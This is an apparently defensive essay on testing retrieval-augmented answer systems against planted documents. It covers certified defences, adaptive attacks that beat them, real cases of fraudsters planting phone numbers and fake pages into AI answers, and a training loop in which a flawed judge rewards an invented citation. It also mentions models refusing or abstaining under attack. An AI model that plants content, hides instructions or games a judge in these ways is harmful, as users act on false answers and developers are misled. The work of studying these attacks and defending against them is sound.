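Two newer methods also rely on most documents being benign, but they are faster because they don't need a separate answer from each document.

*PRA-RAG* normally retrieves eight documents and forms every possible group of three, 56 in all. It turns each group into a list of numbers, finds the group closest to the majority, and gives the language model a weighted average of that group's documents. The method needs most of the groups to be free of planted documents. One planted document leaves 35 clean groups, but two leave only 20, fewer than half.

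Its proof limits how far the combined evidence can shift, but does not guarantee that the answer stays the same. The limit can also be loose. It averaged 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees, for Mistral-7B on Natural Questions under PoisonedRAG. Two texts 90 degrees apart have nothing in common by this measure, so a 70-degree shift could change the meaning a lot.

PRA-RAG let few attacks through but sometimes gave fewer right answers. On HotpotQA with the same model, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded on 3% of questions against PRA-RAG and 24% against RobustRAG. PRA-RAG's accuracy was 37%, compared with 56% for RobustRAG.

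RAGSentinel uses a separate encoder to measure how each document changes the internal representation of the question. It removes the part of the change that all the documents share, then keeps the documents closest to the majority, at most five out of ten. Quan and colleagues prove that no planted document gets through if fewer than half are planted and the encoder separates planted documents clearly enough from genuine ones. An operator can't check the second condition for an attack that nobody has seen, but RobustRAG's voting certificate doesn't depend on that condition.

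RAGSentinel cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 40% to 4% for Mistral-7B when one of the ten documents was planted. When four or five were planted, the attacker's answer became more common than the correct one.

Another approach is to give more weight to documents that seem more reliable, for example because they rank higher in the search. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) does this and handles long answers better than earlier defences that offer guarantees. The defence is only as safe as its reliability scores, since an attacker who can raise a page's ranking also raises its weight.

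### Attacks designed for the defense

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. Testing a defence only on older attacks gives little evidence that it works, because those attacks weren't designed to get past it. For example, Nie and colleagues' attack on systems that rerank their documents usually succeeded where PoisonedRAG usually failed.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defenses against hidden instructions and against users who try to make a model break its rules. Adaptive attacks got past all 12, and most of the attacks had success rates above 90%. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes an earlier study by Zhan and colleagues, in which adaptive attacks got past all eight of the defenses it tested against instructions hidden in documents, with success rates above 50%.

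These percentages don't apply to false facts, because most of the tests measured whether models followed hostile instructions. But filters for planted documents have done badly too. When an attacker could repeatedly check whether Kumar and Sahaym's detector had accepted a document, 97.7% of the attacker's documents eventually got past it. RAGSentinel did better, since attackers who knew its method raised the success rate on HotpotQA only from 8% to at most 11%. However, they had no access to its encoder, and an operator who uses a freely available one can't count on keeping that choice secret.

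*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine setups for protecting secrets against an attacker that learned from its failures. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only ordinary software that checked each reply before the user saw it prevented every leak, across 15,000 attacks. Software can't recognize every false answer the way it can exactly match a known secret, but it could still block a few dangerous errors, such as any dose above a fixed maximum.

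To design an adaptive test, a tester can find out which part of the defence stopped the old attack and look for a way around that part. Kumar and Sahaym count an altered document as a success only if the search still finds it, it still makes the false claim, and it gets past the filter. The tester should also run the new attack without the defence, as Bin Munir and colleagues did, because changing an attack to avoid detection may weaken it. If the adaptive attack fails, how strongly that supports the defence depends on how hard the tester tried, so the tester should report how many versions they tried and what the attacker knew.

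### Measuring the price

To measure what a defense costs, a tester runs the same clean questions with and without it. The most basic measure is

Lost clean accuracy = accuracy without the defense − accuracy with it

This table, from Quan and colleagues, compares several defenses on Natural Questions with Mistral-7B. The attack is PoisonedRAG with one planted document among ten.

| Defense | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Attack success | Seconds per question |
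|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 53% | 40% | 0.49 |
| RobustRAG | 64% | 69% | 11% | 3.15 |
| TrustRAG | 76% | 71% | 18% | 2.80 |
| RAGSentinel | 69% | 63% | 4% | 0.99 |

RobustRAG again did better under attack than without one, so differences of about five points here may be due to chance. RAGSentinel had the lowest attack success rate, but TrustRAG gave more right answers under attack. With RAGSentinel, about a third of the attacked questions got neither the right answer nor the attacker's. The table doesn't show how many of those were abstentions, so a tester has to count them separately in both the clean and attacked runs. If abstentions on clean questions rise from 3% to 10%, users lose answers they would have received without the defence.

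A defense can also remove honest documents, an error called false rejection. Twelve of the 21 evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed didn't report how many honest documents the defense removed at the setting it used. In their own tests, the filter RAGDefender removed 5.7% of honest documents on average. If each removal is independent, a question with ten honest documents has a 44% chance of losing at least one. This may not matter when several documents give the answer, but if the hospital has only one guideline for a drug, the filter would remove it 5.7% of the time. The rate can also vary greatly between collections. TrustRAG's first step removed 1.4% of honest medical documents and 66.5% of honest financial ones.

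Some of the clean questions should concern facts that have changed recently. A filter that compares documents with what a model learned in training might reject a new guideline because the training data contained the old dose. Bin Munir and colleagues tried ten questions about events after the model's training and found that TRIS didn't wrongly remove anything. But the model had learned no answers to those questions, so the test didn't cover cases where it had learned an answer that is now outdated.

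If a filter gives each document a probability *p* of being planted, the operator can set its threshold from the costs of the two mistakes. Suppose that letting a planted document through is ρ times as costly as blocking an honest one. Letting the document through has an expected cost of ρ*p*, and blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The filter should therefore block the document when

*p* ≥ 1 / (1 + ρ)

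If ρ is 20, the threshold is about 4.8%. This threshold works only if the probabilities are accurate. The choice of threshold may also make no difference, because some filters score nearly every document close to 0 or 1. In 12 of the 26 cases that Kumar and Sahaym checked, a threshold calculated from costs didn't change any decisions.

The time and computation needed per answer depend on how the operator runs the system. Xiang and colleagues found that RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an undefended system, while in the table above it took more than six times as long. With 50 retrieved documents, Bin Munir and colleagues counted 31 to 36 model calls per question. A tester should report the time and the number of calls, since running calls in parallel shortens the wait without reducing the number of calls.

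Users pay the price on every question, but the defense helps only on attacked ones. With Llama 3.1 8B on MS MARCO, RAGSentinel lowered accuracy without an attack from 86% to 72%. Under PoisonedRAG, it raised accuracy from 60% to 71% and cut attack success from 32% to 5%. Let *s* be the share of questions that someone attacks, and let *h* be the harm of one attacker's answer, measured in right answers lost. If other wrong answers and abstentions do no further harm, the defense is worthwhile when

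*s* (11 + 27*h*) > 14 (1 − *s*)

If someone attacks 10% of the questions, the attacker's answer has to do at least four times as much harm as losing a right answer. If they attack only 1%, it has to do about 51 times as much.

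## What failures cost the people who rely on the answers

Whether a defense such as RAGSentinel is worth its price depends on how much harm an attacker's answer does. A recommendation for an invented restaurant probably does little, but a fraudster's phone number might do a lot. A wrong answer does harm only if somebody acts on it:

Expected harm = wrong answers × share that people act on × average loss when they do

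The tests described so far estimate the first factor. The other two depend on who reads the answers and what they use them for.

### How readily people act on an answer

Much of the evidence on reliance is indirect. In *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain told Pierre-Louis that the traffic Google sends to other sites has fallen by as much as 70% for certain kinds of searches since AI Overviews appeared. Germain concludes that people take the answers at face value. The fall suggests that fewer people open the sources, but it doesn't show how many would act on a false answer. Someone who looks up Plato's main ideas and stops at the summary isn't necessarily careless. Pierre-Louis said another reason for not clicking is that the linked page often doesn't visibly contain the statement in the summary.

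An operator can measure reliance more directly. Suppose the hospital asks groups of 100 nurses to choose doses for simulated patients. Without the assistant, eight nurses choose a wrong dose. When the assistant supplies a wrong dose, 40 do, so relying on it accounts for 32 of the mistakes. The hospital then adds a warning to check every dose, and the number of nurses who choose a wrong dose falls from 40 to 25.

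The hospital also has to test the warning on right answers, because some nurses may now reject a correct dose and go by memory. Suppose that this raises their mistakes from two in 100 to three. If the assistant is wrong on a share *e* of its answers, the warning prevents more mistakes than it causes when

15*e* > 1 − *e*

A warning on every answer is therefore worthwhile only if *e* is above about 6%. If the assistant is normally wrong 5% of the time, the warning does slightly more harm than good, and nurses may stop reading it. The hospital would do better to show it only for drugs where a wrong dose is dangerous or where someone has a motive to interfere.

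### A hoax that cost nobody anything

In February 2026 Germain published an article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first, citing a contest in South Dakota that never took place. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking to anyone who asked.

The hoax shows that people can be exposed to a false answer, but not that anyone was harmed by it. It also concerned a topic with no competing sources, which was the easiest kind to manipulate in the controlled web studies. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take the title with an article about a later contest, one of the systems still named Germain as champion. Germain suspects that his BBC report on the hoax and several blog posts contributed to this by repeating the claim, even though the report said it was false. If so, publishing a correction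 can make a false claim easier for a search system to find.

Germain also found cases with more at stake. Some AI answers about a medical product drew on a fake study that a company had put online, and some financial answers drew on sponsored articles. He cited a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, it used a list in which a company ranked itself first. Such lists are biased but not always wrong, so the 44% is not an error rate.

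On 15 May 2026, three months after the hoax, Google reworded its spam rules to make clear that they cover AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). Ticong (2026), in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*, connects the change with the BBC's investigation. Google's position, as Ticong reports it, is that it was already enforcing these rules, but they didn't stop Germain's page.

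Google's spam rules now cover "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google may rank an offending site lower or remove it from the results. That protects later users, but not those who already received the false answer, and it does not directly affect ChatGPT.

### Phone numbers that lead to fraudsters

Alex Rivlin, who runs a real estate company in Las Vegas, needed a shuttle to a cruise ship in Venice. He searched Google for Royal Caribbean's customer service number and called the one in the AI Overview. The Washington Post's *Google’s AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025) reports that the person who answered knew the real shuttle prices and pickup points, explained the fees, and offered to waive some of them. Rivlin agreed to pay $768 and gave his card details.

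A man called a false number and paid, then became suspicious because the charge showed an unfamiliar company name. Two bogus charges appeared the next day, and he canceled the card and got the charges reversed. So even this case seems to have ended without a large lasting loss. The Post's reporter found that Google and ChatGPT gave the same number for Disney's and Princess's cruise lines.

The security company Aurascape described a wider campaign in December 2025. When asked for the official Emirates reservations number, an AI assistant gave the number of a fraudulent call center, and a question about booking with British Airways produced the same number. The attackers had placed their numbers on hacked government and university sites, in YouTube descriptions and in Yelp reviews. Aurascape believed this was the first real campaign of its kind, although Rivlin's number seems to have spread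 in much the same way.

In several of Aurascape's tests, the assistant was exposed to the false number in pages it retrieved but still gave the right one. The company's announcement includes no count of victims or losses. Aurascape sells products that protect businesses that use AI, so it has a reason to make the threat look large, but its examples are specific enough for others to check.

A second security company, Vigilance Security, reported a campaign called Dark Sourcery in September 2026. It counted at least 374 affected companies, including Delta Air Lines, Bank of America and Airbnb, according to IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot*. These are mostly brands that the attackers impersonated, which didn't require breaking into the companies' own sites. The count is the security company's own, and it doesn't measure how often chatbots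 give a false phone number or how many people call one.

The researchers called some of the numbers and reached people who offered help with a flight booking or a bank account, and the conversation could then turn to card details, according to Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima*. IlSoftware.it also mentions reports of stolen payment information. Dark Sourcery shows a working fraud and wide exposure, but it gives no figure for losses because the number of victims is unknown.

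Attackers use fake websites as well as phone numbers. Microsoft found some who got AI tools to recommend fake sites for popular PC utilities, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft warns AI chatbots may be sending victims to malicious websites*. The download gave the attackers remote access to the computer, which they could then use to generate cryptocurrency for themselves. A victim may not notice anything as obvious as a strange card charge.

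Ordinary wrong numbers are also common. *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, from the marketing agency Seer Interactive, reports a high error rate, but most of the wrong numbers probably don't lead to a criminal. A caller who reaches a disconnected line or the wrong department soon notices the mistake and loses a few minutes. A fraudster, as Rivlin found, answers in the company's name and is prepared for the caller's doubts. The attacker therefore chooses the wrong answer and makes people more likely to act on it.

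### An ordinary error and who paid for it

Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information, apparently without anyone attacking it. Jake Moffatt asked it about reduced fares for bereaved travelers in November 2022, on the day Moffatt's grandmother died. It replied that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied within a week, and learned that the airline didn't allow applications after travel.

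Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused the refund, arguing that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia disagreed. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024) calls this argument "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot is part of the airline's website.

Moffatt had to prove five things: that the airline owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had made it negligently, that relying on it was reasonable, and that doing so had caused a loss. Rivers accepted all five. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. (The two fares in the decision add up to C$10 more than the total Rivers used, so the award seems to be C$10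 too low.)

The chatbot's reply linked to the page with the correct rule, so Moffatt could have found the mistake by clicking the link. Air Canada cited this in its defense, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. Rivers therefore held the company responsible for the error.

Someone in Rivlin's position has a harder case. The fraudster is the obvious person to sue but may be impossible to find, and Royal Caribbean didn't publish the false number. Google did display it, but the tribunal based Air Canada's duty of care on the commercial relationship between an airline and its passenger, and that reasoning may not cover a search engine describing another company. The two sides would also dispute whether Google had taken reasonable care. Germain points out that Section 230, a US law, generally protects technology companies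 from liability for what their users post but might not protect them when their own AI writes the answer. If courts agree that it doesn't, that would help victims in the United States.

### Ten thousand scattered mistakes and 600 identical ones

Suppose a system answers a million questions and gets 1% of them wrong by accident. Those 10,000 mistakes vary widely in seriousness, and might include a film's release year, a shop's closing time or a tax deadline. Suppose also that 2,000 of the questions ask for one airline's phone number, and that an attack on this question succeeds 30% of the time. The attack produces only 600 wrong answers, but all of them give the same fraudster's number.

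The table adds figures for what happens next. All of them are invented except the average loss to the fraudster, $768, which is the amount Rivlin agreed to pay.

| | Ordinary errors | Planted number |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 10,000 | 600 |
| People who lose money | 500 (5%) | 60 (10%) |
| Average loss | $20 | $768 |
| Total loss | $10,000 | $46,080 |

The attack produces 6% as many wrong answers but more than four times the loss. This result doesn't depend much on the assumption that 10% of the 600 people pay, since the attack does more harm if at least 14 of them do. It depends far more on how serious the ordinary errors are. If 100 of those errors each made somebody miss a tax deadline and lose $1,000, they would add $100,000, and the ordinary errors would then cause the larger loss. An operator therefore has to know which questions the ordinary errors affect, as well as how many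 there are.

The attack would lower the system's average accuracy only slightly, from 99% to about 98.94%. A random check of 1,000 answers would have only a 45% chance of including any of the 600. If it included one, the reviewer would see a single wrong phone number among about ten ordinary mistakes and would have no particular reason to think it mattered more than the others.

Attacks may also be cheap enough to repeat. Liu and colleagues paid $14 for 13 promotional posts. A fraudster who could plant a phone number for a similar sum would profit from the first victim and could afford to target many airlines. Ordinary errors don't multiply this way because nobody profits from them.

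The planted number is easier for the operator to fix, because a single repair can protect everyone who asks. If the system always takes the airline's number from a reliable directory, all 600 wrong answers disappear, whereas 10,000 scattered mistakes may have thousands of different causes.

### When the cited page is the planted one

Users are usually advised to check the citation. This works well when the system has misread or invented something, because the page then contradicts the answer, as Air Canada's did, but not when the answer repeats a false page. Suppose a chatbot gives ten wrong phone numbers, eight because it misread the source and two because somebody planted them in the source. A user who checks every citation will catch the eight, but the other two will match their sources, and the user may trust them more after checking.

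Checking the page's address may not help either. Analysts at the security company ZeroFox searched for a travel brand's contact number and found a false one in a PDF on a University of Michigan shared drive, an address a careful reader might well trust. Looking for a second source can also fail. The people behind Dark Sourcery repeated their contact details across forums, social networks and other sites, so a user who searches for the number to confirm it may find more of the attackers' pages.

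A better check uses a source that the attacker can't write to. Aurascape recommends confirming a number on the company's official site or app. Opening the app or typing in a known address is safest, since a link in the answer may lead to a copy of the site. An old invoice or the back of a bank card works as well. But Rivlin had looked in Royal Caribbean's app before he turned to Google and hadn't found the number. The company told The Washington Post that it shows the number on its websites, apps and invoices. Customers will probably keep asking chatbots if the official number is hard to find.

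Operators can remove much of this burden. Lily Ray, a search specialist, told the Post that people would be safer if Google didn't show AI Overviews for business phone numbers. Ray and Mike Blumenthal, an analyst, also want Google to take such numbers only from its databases of vetted business information. A chatbot without such a database could decline and send the user to the company's own site, but chatbots rarely do this. Seer Interactive found that when asked for a number, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode gave one 99% of the time and ChatGPT 97%.

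The cases also suggest a simple automatic check. In both the Post's investigation and Aurascape's, fraudsters used one false number for several competing companies. A real reservations line for Emirates is unlikely to be British Airways' line as well, so a system could hold back any number that its sources list for rival companies. The check would sometimes wrongly reject the numbers of travel agencies that take bookings for several airlines, and a fraudster could get around it by using a different number for each brand.

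Questions such as which supplement works or which lawyer to hire are harder because they can't be settled by checking a company's website. For matters of health or money, Germain advises finding the page where the information first appeared. This can reveal that a company published the list that ranks it first, but it doesn't help much if the original source is a fake study. A pharmacist or a regulator's database is a better check because the seller can't easily change the information either one provides.

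Some protections work even when every check has failed. Rivlin could cancel his card and reverse the charges, which would have been difficult if he had sent cash. In the hospital, an infusion pump that cannot deliver any dose above a fixed maximum protects the patient whether the wrong dose came from a planted document, an outdated one or a tired nurse.

### When another AI system relies on the answer

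Sometimes the answer goes straight to another program. A search agent may recommend a download that a second agent then installs, or a travel assistant may pay whoever answers the phone number it found. Rivlin became suspicious because the name on the charge was unfamiliar. A program that pays automatically will detect an unfamiliar name only if somebody has set it up to compare the names. It can also repeat the mistake for every customer before anyone sees a bill.

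FAR.AI warned that the reliance can also begin during training, when one model learns from another's judgments. Suppose a hospital trains a small model to answer questions and uses a larger one to judge the answers. The judge accepts 80% of honest answers, but it also accepts every answer that cites a certain impressive-sounding, nonexistent guideline. At first, 1% of the small model's answers cite it.

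After each round, the hospital trains the small model to produce each kind of answer in proportion to how many of them the judge accepted. The ratio of flawed answers to honest ones therefore grows by a factor of 1 / 0.8, or 1.25, each time. After *n* rounds it is

(1 / 99) × 1.25ⁿ

After 21 rounds, more than half of the small model's answers cite the invented guideline. Nobody attacked either model, but training rewarded a rare mistake until it became the usual answer. Meanwhile, the judge's approval rate rose from 80% to 90%, so a developer who watched only that figure would think the model was improving.

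A real training run is messier than this, and a developer might notice the strange citations long before round 21. An attacker could also create the flaw on purpose. If the judge looks up facts in a document collection, a planted guideline can make it approve a false dose, and the small model then learns to give that dose from memory. Deleting the document corrects the judge, but the small model has still learned the false dose.

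A second judge helps only if it doesn't share the first one's flaw, and two models that search the same poisoned collection probably share it. The hospital can instead have a pharmacist check a sample of the approved answers in every round against a copy of the national guideline that neither model can change. If the judge's approval rate rises while the pharmacist's falls, the small model is learning to produce answers the judge approves rather than to give the right dose.

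## Reaching a verdict from the results

To reach a verdict on a question-answering system, an operator compares its test results with the most harm they are willing to accept. Official guidance leaves that limit to the operator. Vassilev and colleagues recommend no level of acceptable risk because it is "highly contextual". The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, covers neither attack testing nor how to interpret results.

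Suppose a hospital and a museum are each choosing between two systems, X and Y. The hospital wants a dosing assistant, and the museum wants a system to answer visitors' questions about opening hours, tickets and parking. Each tests both systems on 400 of its own questions. For simplicity, assume that each system gets the same results at the hospital as at the museum.

### Setting the pass mark before the test

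An operator who sees the results first may choose a pass mark that their favorite system happens to meet. Three numbers are enough to set one in advance. *H* is the harm done by one successful attack, *L* is the expected loss the operator will tolerate from one attacker, and *k* is the number of attempts an attacker gets before somebody notices. The operator can then tolerate a chance *c* that the attacker succeeds at least once:

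*c* = *L* / *H*

If every attempt has the same independent chance of working, the pass mark *m* for a single attempt is

*m* = 1 − (1 − *c*)^(1/*k*)

The museum puts the harm at $50, the cost of a family's wasted trip, and tolerates an expected loss of $20, so *c* is 40%. The hospital puts the harm from a planted dose at $200,000 and tolerates an expected loss of $10,000, so *c* is 5%. If an attacker gets five attempts, the museum's pass mark is 9.7% and the hospital's is 1.0%. With 50 attempts, the museum's mark also falls to 1.0%, so a system that anyone can attack may need a strict mark even when each mistake costs little.

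Both operators also have to allow for chance, so they agree to pass a system only if they can be 95% confident that its true attack success rate is below the mark. In a test of 400 questions, the museum can then pass a system that gives the attacker's answer up to 28 times. The hospital can't pass a system that gives it even once, because the true rate could then plausibly be 1.2%.

Real attempts are rarely independent. NIST, the US standards institute, advises testing attacks over several attempts. In its experiments on hijacking AI agents, repetition raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. Two independent attempts would have given 82%, so some targets probably resisted every attempt. But an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts. If the budget allows, the tester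 should therefore attack each question the full *k* times, count it as lost if any attempt works, and compare the result with *c*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, counts such a campaign as one trial, however many attempts it contains.

### The scorecard

The tester asks each system the 400 questions without an attack, then attacks each question once, using four types of attack on 100 questions each. None of the answers given without an attack matches the attacker's.

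| Outcome | X, no attack | X, attacked | Y, no attack | Y, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 372 | 340 | 380 | 250 |
| Attacker's answer | 0 | 8 | 0 | 110 |
| Other wrong answer | 16 | 16 | 14 | 24 |
| Abstention | 12 | 36 | 6 | 16 |

These counts give the following measures.

| Measure | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 93.0% | 95.0% |
| Accuracy under attack | 85.0% | 62.5% |
| Drop from clean accuracy | 8.0 points | 32.5 points |
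| Drop as a share of clean accuracy | 8.6% | 34.2% |
| Attack success rate | 2.0% | 27.5% |
| All wrong answers, no attack | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| All wrong answers, attacked | 6.0% | 33.5% |
| Abstentions, no attack | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Abstentions, attacked | 9.0% | 4.0% |

Neither system has a certificate, so the figures under attack apply only to the attacks that the tester tried.

Y's lead without an attack is only eight questions, which could be chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two systems question by question. If X and Y disagree on 20 questions, an eight-question lead means Y is right on 14 and X on six. As in the earlier control-run example, that split is too close for a firm conclusion. Under attack, X leads by 90 questions, or 22.5 points, with a margin of error of about six points.

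Y is weak because the attacker can choose its answer to more than a quarter of the questions. Under attack, it gives 130 fewer right answers and 120 more wrong ones. X gives 32 fewer right answers but only 8 more wrong ones, because it abstains 24 more times. Y would still be more accurate than X overall if attackers reached fewer than about 8% of questions, but it would give fewer wrong answers only if they reached fewer than 1.8%.

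X passes for the museum because it gave the attacker's answer eight times, well below the limit of 28. It fails for the hospital, whose limit was zero. The true rate at which X gives the attacker's answer might be as low as 1%, but the hospital wanted evidence that it was lower than that, and the test doesn't provide any. X meets the hospital's other two requirements, at least 92% of answers right without an attack and 85% under one, though it only just meets the second.

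Y fails for both. It might suit an operator whose documents only a few trusted people can edit, but that would be a different threat model.

### What zero failures prove

Suppose X had never given the attacker's answer. If its true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time is the solution of

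(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

By the rule of three, zero failures in 400 cases allows a true failure rate of up to 0.75%, which would satisfy the hospital. Drug-safety specialists use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it works for subgroups too. For each of the four attack types, zero failures in 100 cases allows a true rate of up to 3%. To show that the rate is no higher than 1% for every type, the hospital would need about 300 questions per type with no failures.

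*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects. The equivalent question for a QA system is whether the attack could have worked. Kaur recommends checking this by running the attack on a system that testers know is vulnerable. Y serves as that system here, and the attacks fooled it 110 times, which shows that they can succeed.

Kaur also calculates how much a test with no failures should change someone's mind. Suppose the hospital thinks true failure rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely. Zero failures in 400 cases is 7.5 times as probable if the rate is 0.5%. If using a system with the higher rate would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying one with the lower rate, the hospital needs a result that is at least 100 times as probable at the lower rate. That takes 915 cases without a failure.

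### Checking the denominators in SearchGEO

In SearchGEO, the search-agent test by Chen and colleagues, no attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded. The test has 308 cases per model, 44 clean and 264 attacked. The published attack success rates correctly use 264 as the denominator. Gemini 3 Flash's 31.4%, for example, is 83 of 264.

The choice of denominator could change a verdict on Claude. Dividing three by 308 gives 0.97%, just under the hospital's pass mark, while dividing by 264 gives 1.14%, just over it.

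Even 1.1% is optimistic, because the 264 cases are 44 questions, each attacked in six ways. A model that recognizes a doubtful product in one attack may well recognize it in the other five. Kaur gives a standard correction for such groups:

effective number of cases = *n* / (1 + (*g* − 1)ρ)

Here *g* is the number of cases per question, and ρ measures how closely results on the same question agree, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). If ρ is 0.1, the 264 cases count as 176 independent cases, and the limit is about 1.7%. If ρ is 1, they count as only 44, and the limit is nearly 7%. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation and recommends that published limits use a statistical model of the groups. The tester can't estimate ρ from results that are all zero, so they have to assume a value or estimate it from other systems.

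The 7% limit also applies for a simpler reason. An attacker will use whichever attack works best, and SearchGEO has only 44 cases of each type. Citation chains are the most effective attack on average. None of the 44 succeeded against Claude, but that result is consistent with a success rate of up to 6.8%, even if all 44 questions are independent. Claude's zero against hidden instructions is weaker evidence of robustness, because those attacks succeeded in only 2 of 572 cases across all 13 models.

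The test of where the planted pages ranked has a smaller problem. Two of its success rates, 76.7% and 69.0%, can't come from 44 questions. They match 33 of 43 and 29 of 42, so a few cases seem to be missing. This hardly affects the conclusion, but readers wouldn't have to work out the counts if the paper had printed them.

Reused material causes the same problem in ordinary accuracy tests. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error (the usual measure of sampling uncertainty). According to *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), such corrections still understate the uncertainty when the questions come from only a few sources.

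### When an average hides one bad attack

GPT-5.4 nano, a small model in SearchGEO, endorsed the attacker's product in 17 of 264 cases, or 6.4%. Its failure rate was much higher in some kinds of cases, even though the overall rate looks low enough for the museum. It failed in ten of the 44 citation chains (22.7%) and in 21.2% of the consumer technology cases, but in none of the health cases.

The remedy is to apply the pass mark to each attack type as well as to the total. Suppose X's eight failures were split three, two, two and one among the four types. The worst type then has a failure rate of 3%, which could plausibly be as high as about 7.6%, so X still passes for the museum. If all eight had come from one type, the overall score would be the same, but the rate for that type would be 8% and could plausibly be as high as 14%, so X would fail for the museum too.

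### When the automated judge is wrong

The counts for X and Y are accurate only if every answer is labeled correctly. Another language model often does the labeling, and researchers seldom check its labels. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on measuring language models' uncertainty. Of the 61 that used an automated judge, only 14 compared its labels with people's.

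Recent studies differ on how closely automated judges match people. On short factual questions, the judge in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) agreed with a human on 98% to 100% of answers. On legal questions, *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found 88.3% agreement. That judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%, so it put accuracy at about 62%, while people put it at 72%. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a test of a policy assistant for students, the judge was too lenient. GPT-5.4 gave the assistant's answers an average of 1.44 out of 2 for correctness, and people gave them 1.24. Because the direction of the error varies, a tester can't apply a standard correction to judges' scores.

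Automated judges may do worst on answers that a system gives under attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 responses to attacks that one automated judge had marked as harmful. People rated only 1,437 of them, or 22%, as harmful. (The paper seems to swap the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.) On a balanced sample, four other automated judges did little better than chance on average. But recognizing a name or a dose that the tester wrote down in advance should be easier than judging whether content is harmful.

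Changing the judge can also change which system looks weaker. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack on two old Claude models. With a rule-based judge, the attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the share of flagged answers that people confirm. This removes false alarms but not the successes that the judge missed. A fuller estimate is

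true successes ≈ flagged answers × share confirmed + other answers × share missed

Suppose the judge had produced the scorecard, and people confirmed 90% of the answers it flagged but found that it had missed a success in 2% of the others. Y's 110 successes would fall slightly to about 105, while X's eight would nearly double to 15, or 3.8% of the questions. The better a system does, the more its result depends on the judge's misses, so people should check a random sample of the answers the judge did not flag. If they read 150 and find no misses, the judge may still have missed successes in up to 2% of the unflagged answers.

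With only 400 questions, people could read every attacked answer. *The RAT* (2026) found that when an automated judge often accepted wrong answers, even a large number of its labels couldn't replace a modest number of human ones. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem in RAGSTRESS by using multiple-choice questions, which software can score exactly, but they caution that their findings may not carry over to open-ended answers.

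In SearchGEO, GPT-5.4 mini was both the judge and one of the 13 models under test. Claude Opus 4.7 gave all the same labels on a sample of GPT-5.4 mini's answers, which is reassuring, but nobody rechecked the full set.

### Refusals and later changes

A system can also look robust because it refuses to answer more often under attack. X's abstentions rise from 12 in the clean run to 36 in the attacked run. An attacker who wants to stop the system from answering would count the extra 24 as successes. They make up 6% of the questions, three times X's official attack success rate.

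The verdict also depends on what counts as a refusal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had denied that OpenClaw, which is real software, or its add-ons existed. It stopped doing so when Chen and colleagues changed four of the requests to ask only for information. Its false-rejection rate on those four fell to zero, but it still gave no useful answer to three of them.

A correct verdict can also become outdated. Chen and colleagues warn that the model behind a product name can change over time, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* notes that companies often update or withdraw models without notice. The search index changes too, as sites add and delete pages. An operator may not notice these changes unless they repeat part of the test.

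The museum could attack X with the same 50 questions every month and investigate if X gives the attacker's answer four or more times. If X's true rate is still 2%, the check will raise a false alarm in about 2% of months. If the rate has risen to 10%, the check will catch the increase about 75% of the time in any one month. The check will miss new kinds of attack, so the museum also needs to run occasional new adaptive tests.

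### What the report must state

Kaur reviewed nine public documents in which AI developers reported safety tests. Only one result included both the exact number of failures and the exact number of cases, and none of the documents explained how much the cases depended on each other. In one of the documents, Anthropic reported that Claude 2, an old model, gave a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so a reader can't work out how often a user would receive a harmful response.

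The EvalEval Coalition, a research group that catalogs AI evaluations, treats any missing detail as a claim that the evaluator has not made. Another team needs these details to repeat a verdict:

- The threat model, including the number of attempts per question and whether the attacker knew about the defenses.
- The pass marks, the costs behind them, and the date when the operator set them.
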